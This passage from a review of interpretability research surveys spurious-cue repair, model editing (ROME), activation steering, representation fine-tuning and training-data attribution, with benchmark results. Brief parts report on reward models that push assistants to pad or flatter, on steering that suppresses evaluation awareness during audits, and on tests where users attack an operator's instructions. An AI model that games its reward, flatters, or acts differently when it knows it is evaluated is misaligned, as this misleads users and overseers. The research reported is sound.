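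| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Classifier trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier had mostly learned to recognise gender. SHIFT more than tripled its accuracy on the worst group before any retraining. The methods in the rows with gender labels are demanding comparisons because they use information that SHIFT does not. SHIFT, which relies on human judgement instead, still did as well overall and better on the worst group. The researchers could not try the same procedure with individual neurons because they could not tell what the neurons represented. This is good evidence that SAE features were the right units for this task.

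The last row shows a simple alternative to SHIFT. Because the language model's weights stay fixed throughout, this method amounts to retraining the final layer on balanced data. It does slightly better than SHIFT on the worst group, but SHIFT has the advantage of needing no balanced data.

Marks and colleagues also say that SHIFT works even when its user does not know the cue in advance. Their experiment does not really test this, because the people who judged the features had put the gender cue into the data. Anyone who already suspected that gender was the cue could also have deleted names and pronouns from the biographies and retrained the model, but the experiment does not include this baseline.

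*SAEBench* (2025) turned SHIFT into an automatic test of SAE quality. It scores the share of the possible improvement that ablation achieves:

score = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_balanced − A_biased)

With the overall accuracies in the table, SHIFT before retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. But the benchmark uses labels for the cue to select which features to ablate, so it measures how cleanly an SAE isolates a known cue. Researchers still use it for this purpose, as in *Aligned Training* (2026).

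The repair may also depend on which SAE the developer uses, because SAEs trained from different random starting points learn different features. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) matched features between pairs of these SAEs in two image models. Ablating the matching feature had nearly the same effect as ablating the original in 12% to 70% of cases, depending on the model, layer and number of features.

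### Retraining the last layer

Two years before SHIFT, Kirichenko and colleagues showed that a simpler method works well against spurious cues. They train a network in the ordinary way, discard its last layer, and fit a new one on a small set of examples in which every group is equally common. The method doesn't require anyone to inspect features, and fitting the new layer takes minutes.

| Task | Spurious cue | Worst group, before → after | Average, before → after |
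| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mention of a social group | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

The results were close to those of Group DRO, a leading method that trains the whole network with extra weight on the worst group. The averages fell because they are calculated with the groups in their original proportions, where the cue helps.

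Retraining one layer works because the network has usually learned the right features too but gives them too little weight. To show this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on images in which background and bird always matched. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. With a probe on the last layer's activations, they could often recover the right answer from a network that had not used it. They say this insight led them to the method. Developers can use the method without looking inside the network, but its inventors looked inside to devise it, so it also counts as an interpretability success under the broad definition favoured by Potts and by Orgad and colleagues.

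The method fails if the information is lost before the last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) found that this sometimes happens and improved worst-group accuracy by using features from every layer. A more basic limitation is that balancing the data requires knowing what the cue is and which examples contain it. Some methods partly avoid this by treating the examples that a first model gets wrong as the rare ones and giving them more weight. One of these, Just Train Twice, reached 86.7% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, although tuning it still required group labels.

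Delzer and Bender compared both approaches in image classifiers under harder conditions, with few images, very strong cues and hardly any counterexamples even for tuning. Methods based on explanations generally beat Group DRO and last-layer retraining. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which generates images changed just enough to flip the model's answer and adds them to the training data, was the most consistent. The study suggests that simple rebalancing loses its advantage when balanced examples are scarce, as they often are in medicine. Bender is also an author of Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

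### Do explanations reveal a cue that nobody suspects?

In the horse case, the researchers looked at a heatmap and noticed something odd. Two studies tested whether other people can do this reliably.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to tell birds from dogs using images that showed every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it sorted pictures showing only sky or only bamboo with 97% accuracy. Heatmaps from most of the methods they tried marked the background.

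Fifty-four people then acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers and rated, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend each one. With three kinds of heatmap, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for sound models and 2, 2 and 3 for models that relied on the background. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps for those models marked the wrong part of the picture, yet some still recommended them. Participants rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, mainly because they could see its wrong answers.

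The second study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), examined what happens when the user doesn't know which cue to look for. The researchers planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to an image switched its answer to the category paired with that cue more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

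In the hand X-rays, heatmaps from models that relied on the tag had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that marks only the tag, where 1 means identical. Heatmaps from models that ignored the tag still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a user who sees the tag highlighted cannot conclude that the model relies on it. A user who inspects only images without a tag will not see one highlighted at all. Blur was hard to detect even for someone looking for it.

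The study also had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues but not the other. The table gives median ratings for dog-breed classifiers, again from 1 to 5.

| Explanation shown | Not warned: sound model | Not warned: faulty model | Warned: sound model | Warned: faulty model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
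| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Heatmaps and concept scores made unwarned participants more doubtful of the faulty model, but their median rating was 3, the middle of the scale, so they did not reject it. Only participants who had both a warning and the concept scores rejected it. Concept scores require someone to name the concept first, which again assumes that the cue is known.

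*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the conclusion, using a different measure to argue that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as detection. Explanations from a faulty model can differ measurably from those of a sound one, but a developer who has only the faulty model cannot make that comparison. Both user studies tested tools that predate sparse autoencoders, so they provide little evidence of how well people would do with a list of features like the one in SHIFT.

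### Medical images and reward models

Pictures of skin lesions often contain plasters or rulers. Plasters appear mostly beside harmless lesions, so a model may learn that a plaster means no cancer. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, start from a few images with such an artifact and train a probe to find its direction h in the activations a(x). They then score every other image:

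s(x) = h · a(x)

A person checked the highest-scoring images and corrected their labels, and the researchers then retrained the probe. They used the resulting labels to reduce models' reliance on artifacts in skin images, digestive-tract images, chest X-rays and heart recordings. Here interpretability supports simple retraining, because the probe reduces the work of producing the labels that rebalancing needs.

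Rebalancing is hard to beat once those labels exist. *MIMM-X* (2025) describes a training method that separates the signs of disease from sex, age and a third correlated factor. On a chest X-ray task, ordinary training scored 85.4% when the test data had the same correlations as the training data and 57.4% when they were reversed. With the correlations reversed, rebalancing scored 69.4% and the new method scored 70.2%.

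For large language models, most of the recent work concerns reward models, which score answers during post-training so that the assistant learns to give better ones. Reward models tend to favour long answers regardless of quality, so the assistant can learn to pad its answers. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) looked for neurons that track length and other biases chosen in advance, and suppressed them, changing under 2% of all neurons. On two chat benchmarks, language models trained on preferences from the corrected reward models, which had 2 and 7 billion weights, did about as well as those trained with a leading reward model of 70 billion weights.

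Other results are less encouraging. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a correction for length bias that uses a probe for length. On data unlike those used to build the probe, the correction raised the correlation between length and reward in one model from 0.37 to 0.44. That model had already been trained against length bias, so there was less to correct. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that suppressing one cue can shift training pressure to correlated cues, such as flattery or a confident tone. A correction that measures only length would miss that shift.

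None of these experiments repaired a model in use at a hospital or in a commercial product. Orgad and colleagues count targeted repairs among the most actionable results of interpretability, but call them "not yet fully practical".

### Known and unknown cues

If developers know the cue and can collect balanced examples, retraining the last layer takes little compute and usually works about as well as methods that involve inspecting features. Interpretability is more useful when such examples are rare or do not exist, and SHIFT is the clearest demonstration of this.

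Nobody can balance data against an unknown cue or write a test for it. The blue borders in the aeroplane pictures are the best example here of a real discovery, because the researchers had neither planted nor suspected them. But Delzer and Bender found that the same grouping technique works poorly on complex features and on cues with few counterexamples. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs are better at finding unknown concepts than at other tasks, though simple baselines can also reveal spurious correlations.

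Newer methods try to automate the search for spurious cues. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) looks for concepts that an image model uses for a category even though they rarely appear with it in unbiased data. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) looks for the cue in the weight changes from fine-tuning, and proves that this can work without labels under certain assumptions. The guarantee does not hold when the cue and the task naturally occur together. *SPELUNKA* (2026) has one model caption the images, extracts objects and settings from the captions, and checks which of them correlate with the studied model's answers, without using activations.

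All these methods produce candidate cues, and someone who knows the task still has to decide which are spurious. The Fisher vector classifier also recognised boats mainly by the water beneath them. Water is reasonable evidence for a boat, and relying on it did little harm on the benchmark. But when Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the classifier on a shipwreck on land, it predicted "aeroplane".

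## Experiments on editing and steering trained models

Model editing changes a trained model's weights, and steering changes its activations. Both are more ambitious than the repairs for spurious cues, which remove something from a model, because they try to make the model state a new fact or adopt a new behaviour. Both grew out of findings about how models store information, and prompting and fine-tuning are alternatives to them.

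### How ROME finds and changes a fact

Each layer of a transformer contains an attention component and a feed-forward network, which processes each token's activation separately. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated which of these components supply a fact, such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times.

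1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens that name the subject, so the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carried the missing information.

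The effect of an activation is the probability it brings back:

effect = P(right answer | noise, one activation restored) − P(right answer | noise)

Across 1,000 facts in the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model finishes reading its name.

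Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats one weight matrix W in such a network as a memory. The matrix maps a key k, which represents the subject, to a value Wk, which represents the information the model stores about the subject. Editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris takes three steps.

1. Run the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle", and average the activations that enter W. This gives the key k\*.
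2. Search for an output v\* that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that it still knows what kind of thing the Space Needle is.
3. Change W so that k\* produces v\*:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ,  Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia. The update has rank one because it is a single column multiplied by a single row. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*, so the Space Needle now produces the Paris output. For any other key k, the output changes by

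Ŵk − Wk = [(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)] × (v\* − Wk\*)

The fraction in square brackets is 1 for the Space Needle and close to 0 for a key that has little in common with it. If the fraction for another Seattle landmark were 0.1, that landmark's output would change a tenth as much as the Space Needle's. This update disturbs the existing memories the least, measured by squared error, of any update that maps k\* to v\*.

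To test the method, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to which a model initially assigns low probability. The table shows results for 7,500 of them, edited into GPT-2 XL one at a time.

| Method | New answer beats the old one | Same, with the question reworded | Similar subjects keep their answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
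| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND, a network trained to predict weight changes | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning inserted the new answer as reliably as ROME, but it either spread the answer to similar subjects or failed when the wording changed. ROME avoided both problems, so it clearly beat its baselines on single edits. Knowledge Neurons, another method from interpretability research, edits the neurons that seem most responsible for a fact, but it hardly worked.

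### Did causal tracing produce the method?

Meng and colleagues presented ROME's success as confirmation that they had found where facts are stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the link between tracing and editing for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, already reproduced correctly, traced each one, and then edited it at nine different layers. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work best at the layers where a fact's tracing effect is largest.

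Larger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. Many facts had their largest tracing effects in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet ROME could still rewrite them at layer 6.

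Hase and colleagues got the same result when they scored edits by reworded questions or similar subjects, and when they used a second dataset, GPT-2 XL or other editing methods, including fine-tuning. This makes it less likely that the result was due only to ROME's high scores, which averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last and may have left little variance to explain. The researchers also redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing, by adding noise to the subject's name and training the model to give the right answer anyway. Tracing then explained about 3% more of the variance, and always editing an early-to-middle layer was still the better policy.

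Their tentative explanation is that information about a subject builds up over many layers, and a strong edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing shows which activations carry a fact during a normal run, but it doesn't show where best to intervene.

This weakens the claim that the finding produced the method, but does not refute it. Trying a few layers would have been enough to find a good one. Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with drawing attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Both feed-forward networks and attention can show large effects in tracing, so tracing did not settle which to edit. Editing experiments showed that feed-forward weights are the better target. The update formula combines Geva and colleagues' 2021 account of feed-forward layers as memories with mathematical models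 of associative memory from the 1970s. ROME therefore owes its design to interpretability, but less to causal tracing than its inventors suggested.

Later papers differ in whether they use causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits models' moral judgements, applies ROME at a software toolkit's default layer without running causal tracing. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) ran causal tracing on a two-layer toy model and edited the first layer because its effects were larger. Tracing also influences edits indirectly through the defaults, since the default layer for GPT-J, layer 6, came from tracing results averaged over many facts.

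### Side effects and long sequences of edits

Meng and colleagues used their editing method, ROME, to change the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL. The edited model then wrote that Curie had worked with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister, and was known for inventing the first vaccine. The edit had carried over to new sentences, as it should, but the model also invented details of a medical career. After the ROME edit, the model still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as it had before, whereas two rival editing methods moved him into medicine too.

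Meng and colleagues also reported that an edit works in only one direction, so changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle". Fifteen volunteers compared ROME's texts with those from the more cautious version of fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to find ROME's texts more consistent with the new fact, but found them somewhat less fluent. Meng and colleagues described ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge and did not intend it for large-scale use.

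Editing one fact in a model should also change the answers that depend on it. For example, if an edit gives a country a new prime minister, the model's answer about the prime minister's spouse should change too. *MQuAKE* (2023) tested edited models on such questions and found that they usually recalled the new fact but failed badly on questions about its consequences. The models evidently do not retrieve every related answer from the place that the edit changed.

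Each ROME edit slightly disturbs the model's other memories, and these disturbances can add up over many edits. MEMIT, a successor from the same group, spreads each update over several layers so that it can insert many facts at once. Keeping a model up to date, however, means making edits one after another. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tested this with a newer editor, RoSE, on two open models with 7 and 8 billion weights. On Llama-3.1-8B, RoSE's overall score fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40, which is still a small number of edits for keeping a model up to date. On Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 64.9% after 40 edits, still ahead of the other methods.

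Earlier reported success rates were also too high. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that many tests had fed the model the correct answer token by token while it was answering. Without that help, single edits succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with the 96.8% reported in earlier work. Existing methods broke down within 1,000 sequential edits.

Much of the recent research therefore tries to keep models stable over long sequences of edits, including *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) and *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026). Another approach leaves the weights unchanged and trains small changes to the activations. In *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025), adding facts one at a time performed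 only moderately worse than training on them together, and much better than older editing methods. But the experiment reset the model after each cluster of facts, so it does not show how well the method would work over months of use.

Most of these comparisons leave out the simplest baseline, which is to put the new fact in the prompt. *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (2023) tried this on GPT-J, adding a few worked examples, and found success rates competitive with weight editing and fewer side effects. Chatbots generally get recent facts in a similar way, through web search results added to the prompt. No major developer is publicly known to update its assistant with ROME or its successors. Weight editing could still be worthwhile when the changes don't fit in the prompt, or when people who download the model should not be able to undo them.

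### Two ways to build a steering vector

In the earlier example of the medical assistant, a developer built the steering vector v from the average difference between activations on contrasting texts. If the average activation is (3, 1) on texts with a concept and (1, 1) on texts without it, v is (2, 0). Whatever the two sets of texts share cancels out, but v will contain any other differences between them, so they should differ in little besides the concept.

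A sparse autoencoder provides vectors without contrasting examples. Each feature in its dictionary has a direction d, and a developer can add a multiple of d to the activations. Alternatively, the developer can hold the feature at a fixed strength c:

h′ = h + (c − z)d

Here z is the feature's current strength. If z is 2 and the developer wants 10, the developer adds 8d. In 2024, Anthropic increased the strength of a feature in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began to talk about the bridge. With an SAE, the developer doesn't have to collect examples but must trust the feature's label. The label describes the texts on which the feature is strong, not the effect of increasing that strength, which Anthropic tested next.

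### Anthropic's test on social bias

In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), researchers selected 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political views. They varied the strength of each from −20 to 20 and measured the effects on two tests of general knowledge and on questions covering 11 kinds of bias. For all 29 features, steering between −5 and 5 had relatively little effect on general knowledge. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply, and at the extremes the model sometimes became unusable.

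Within that range, many features had the expected effect. Raising a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and raising one for left-wing ideology reduced it by 47%. But the anti-abortion feature also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration increased them by only 3.9%. A feature that researchers had labelled "gender bias awareness" raised the gender bias score by 10%, the opposite of what its name suggests, and the age bias score by 13%.

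Anthropic concluded that the contexts in which a feature is active do not reliably predict its effects. The most encouraging results came from two features, one for neutrality and one for balancing multiple perspectives, which reduced bias in all nine categories of one benchmark. Raising the multiple-perspectives feature from 0 to 5 cut the age bias score by 17% and the overall bias score by about 3%, with no loss of accuracy on that benchmark.

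The study tested 29 features out of millions, so others may behave better or worse, and it relied on multiple-choice questions. In a small side experiment on abortion and immigration, rewording the prompt was about as effective and as precise as steering. Anthropic called for careful testing before anyone deploys a steered model.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison on a much larger scale. The team included Potts, who defends the field's record on architecture, and Geiger, who had conceded that researchers often avoid strong baselines. They used two open Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and sampled 500 concepts for each of four layers from the published labels of SAE features.

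The steering task is to answer an ordinary instruction while working in a given concept. For example, the model might have to give cooking advice that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 2 on three criteria: whether it includes the concept, whether it follows the instruction and whether it is fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

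An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, and a zero on any criterion makes the overall score zero, so a method can't score well by repeating the concept endlessly. For each concept, the researchers chose the best steering strength on five instructions and measured the result on five others.

The benchmark also tests how well a method detects texts that contain the concept. The detection score is the probability that the method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

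| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 to 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, fine-tuning that acts on activations | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA, fine-tuning that adds small matrices to the weights | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering vector | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
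| Word counts | – | 0.914 |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as SAE steering. The gap widened on the larger Gemma-2-9B, where prompting's score rose to about 1.07 while SAE features stayed below 0.2. The probe detected concepts almost perfectly but could barely steer the model, so finding a direction that tracks a concept does not necessarily give control over it. Detection was also easier than this result suggests, since a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914.

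The concepts came from SAE labels, which should help SAEs, but a language model had written the labels, and many were shallow or wrong. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose a better feature for each concept, detection rose to 0.917, but steering fell slightly to 0.157. Prompting also had an advantage, because OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the prompts. This advantage is realistic, since any developer can do the same.

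Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated SAEs. They matched SAE features to topics using user tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept only the best matches. SAE steering then came close to AxBench's score for LoRA but still trailed prompting. The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it sounds, because the LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts, while the SAE scores came from topics the SAEs were known to represent well. Prompting also scored higher on the new topics than on the original concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

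### Do more interpretable features steer better?

*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether SAEs steer poorly because their features are still too hard to interpret. It used 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. The researchers measured interpretability by having a language model describe each feature from examples and then predict which new texts would activate it, with more accurate predictions counting as higher interpretability. They measured steering with AxBench's scoring.

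They then compared every pair of SAEs to see whether the more interpretable one also steered better. Their statistic, Kendall's τ, is 1 if the two rankings always agree, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. It was 0.298, which means that the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, leaving ties aside, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

Many features have almost no effect on the output, which could have hidden a stronger relationship. Wang and colleagues therefore amplified one feature at a time, measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next token changed, and kept the features with the largest changes in either direction.

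| Model | Steering score, all features | Steering score, selected features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.399 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.289 |

Selecting features more than doubled the scores, although the researchers kept the best-scoring group of features for each SAE, which probably exaggerates the improvement. Among the selected features, which are the ones a developer would want to use, interpretability no longer predicted the scores (τ fell to 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero). The result concerns one automatic measure of interpretability, and a label can still help a person decide which features to try. But it undermines the expectation that making SAEs easier to interpret will also make them better for steering models.

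### Representation fine-tuning

AxBench's table contains a better result for interpretability than its headline suggests. The best method after prompting, LoReFT, descends directly from interpretability research, although Wu and colleagues count it among the fine-tuning baselines. *ReFT* (2024), the paper that introduced it, starts from an experiment for testing where a model represents a concept. Researchers run the model on two inputs and copy part of the activation from one run into the other:

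h′ = h + Rᵀ(Rs − Rh)

Here h is the activation from the first input, s is the activation from the second, and R picks out a few directions in which to make the swap. If the model's answer changes as if the concept had changed, those directions carry the concept. LoReFT replaces the copied part, Rs, with a value that the method learns from training examples:

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

Training adjusts R, W and b so that the model gives the desired answers, while the model's own weights stay fixed. This turns a tool for testing hypotheses into a fine-tuning method that trains 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA.

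On eight tests of common-sense reasoning with Llama-3 8B, LoReFT averaged 86.6%, compared with 80.8% for LoRA and 85.2% for DoRA, an improved version of LoRA. Llama-2 7B trained with LoReFT to follow instructions won 85.6% of comparisons against an older OpenAI model, while the fully fine-tuned and LoRA versions won about 81%. LoReFT did worse than LoRA on arithmetic, where the model writes out several steps, scoring 42.6% to LoRA's 46.9% with LLaMA 7B. *ReFT* suggests that the effect of changing the prompt's activations fades as the answer gets longer.

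Orgad and colleagues list this method alongside model editing as a concrete and well-tested result of interpretability, and the way it was derived supports them. But the paper that introduced the method also tests a simpler variant, DiReFT, which drops the swap and adds a learned correction to the activations, much as LoRA adds one to the weights. DiReFT scored 85.4% on the common-sense tests, so it kept most of the gain over LoRA without the part of the formula that came from the swapping experiment. The more general idea, that activations are a good place to intervene, seems to have mattered more. People can also use the learned directions without knowing what they mean.

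LoReFT's advantage may not hold for larger models. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by an overlapping team, applied LoReFT to Gemma-3-27B. With the standard training objective, LoReFT scored 0.129 on the steering task, compared with 1.547 for prompting. A more thorough search for good settings might raise LoReFT's score.

### Where prompts fail

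A user can override a prompt with more text, for example by telling a chatbot to ignore an operator's instruction never to mention a certain subject, but can't alter a steering vector this way. Developers also use steering where instructions work poorly, such as to suppress evaluation awareness during audits or to change what a model learns in training.

The same paper tested steering against such attacks. Its training method, RePS, trains a vector on pairs of answers, one with the concept and one without. Adding the vector should make the answer with the concept more likely, and removing its direction from the activations should make the other answer more likely. The table compares these vectors with prompts on two Gemma-3 models, again on a scale from 0 to 2.

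| Task | 12B: prompt | 12B: vector | 27B: prompt | 27B: vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add a concept | 1.486 | 1.230 | 1.547 | 1.269 |
| Suppress a concept | 1.297 | 1.035 | 1.258 | 1.031 |
| Suppress while the user attacks the instruction | 0.427 | 0.870 | 0.275 | 0.734 |

Resistance to attack is the clearest case in which steering does something that a prompt cannot. Prompts still worked better in ordinary use, but steering vectors scored at least twice as high as prompts under attack. The prompt failed more badly on the larger model, which follows instructions better and so obeys the attacker more readily.

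The last row covers only 20 rules, similar to the formatting rules that operators write into system prompts. The vector's advantage also depends on the attack. When users instead filled the prompt with many examples of rule-breaking, a reminder placed after the user's message worked about as well as the vector, although the reminder sometimes leaked the operator's instructions. The researchers did not test fine-tuning against either attack. Steering would have to beat that baseline next, because users cannot remove fine-tuned weights either.

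## Experiments on repairing training data

Editing and steering correct a model after it has learned something unwanted. Developers can instead look for the training examples responsible, remove or reweight them, and train again. The retrained model needs no extra vector or monitor while it runs. Finding those examples is the hard part, because a post-training dataset can hold hundreds of thousands of examples and a fault may affect only one in a thousand.

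### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model's loss (its error, as training measures it) on a test example would change if developers had left out one training example z. An exact answer would require retraining the model once for every training example. The estimate needs only the finished model:

change in L(test) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training examples. The gradient ∇L(z) gives how quickly the loss on z changes as each weight changes, which determines how training on z adjusts the weights. ∇L(test) gives the same for the test example. If the two examples would adjust the weights in similar directions, the result is usually positive, meaning the test loss would rise without z, so z was helpful. A negative result means z was harmful.

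H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Removing z barely moves the weights in directions where the loss curves sharply, because moving them would quickly raise the loss on the other examples, but it can move them a long way where the loss is nearly flat. Multiplying the gradient of the loss on z by the inverse, H⁻¹, accounts for this by shrinking the gradient in the sharply curved directions and stretching it in the flat ones. The result is an estimate of how far the weights would move if z were removed.

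In a simple example, a model has a single weight θ and predicts θ for everyone, with loss ½(x − θ)². Its training data are 99 values of 10 and one typing error, 110, so training sets θ to the average, 11. The curvature is 1 and the gradient at the error is 11 − 110 = −99. The formula therefore estimates that removing the error would change θ by −99/100, to 10.01, and retraining without the error gives 10.

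The estimate is much rougher for large networks. H has a row and a column for every weight, so researchers have to approximate it. The derivation also assumes that training ended at the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss surface, which is rarely true of neural networks.

Koh and Liang brought the method to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). In one experiment, they flipped the labels on 10% of the emails used to train a spam filter. Checking emails in order of influence uncovered the wrong labels sooner than checking them at random or in order of training loss. Training loss is the more important baseline because it takes almost no extra computation.

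In a more recent example, *CUPID* (2025), Agia and colleagues studied robots that learn by imitating human demonstrations. They estimated how much each demonstration helped or harmed the robot's success rate and discarded the harmful ones. Orgad and colleagues report that this gave state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original training data.

Orgad and colleagues count both studies as interpretability, which fits their broad definition. But an influence function links training examples to outputs without showing which features or components inside the network produce them, and researchers can check it by retraining, without examining activations. Like most of the architecture cases, these successes are therefore little evidence that probes or sparse autoencoders are useful.

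### Choosing facts with a truth probe

Probes can also select training data. Developers often fine-tune models on accurate text to reduce hallucination (fluent but false statements). Earlier studies of short answers found that this can instead increase hallucination when the facts are unfamiliar to the model. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (Newman, Ravichander et al., 2025) tested whether a model's activations could help choose better training text.

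Three chat models with about 7 billion weights each wrote biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. The researchers split these texts into single claims, filtered the claims, merged the remaining ones into new texts and fine-tuned the models on them. One filter kept claims that a checking program found support for in Wikipedia. The other kept claims that a probe classified as true from the model's activations. The table shows the results for one of the models, Mistral-7B, on biographies of people who were not in the training data.

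| Training data | Claims supported by Wikipedia | Claims per answer | Refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Wikipedia text, filtered by probe | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| Model's own text, random claims kept | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Model's own text, filtered by Wikipedia | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Model's own text, filtered by probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

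The probe accounts for only part of the rise from 29.6% to 76.6%. All the fine-tuned models wrote much shorter answers and refused far more often, and keeping random claims was enough to reach 53.4%. The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, where the probe adds 7.1 points. The probe also did better in the other eight combinations of model and topic, although once by only 0.1 points, and its average lead was 4.8 points.

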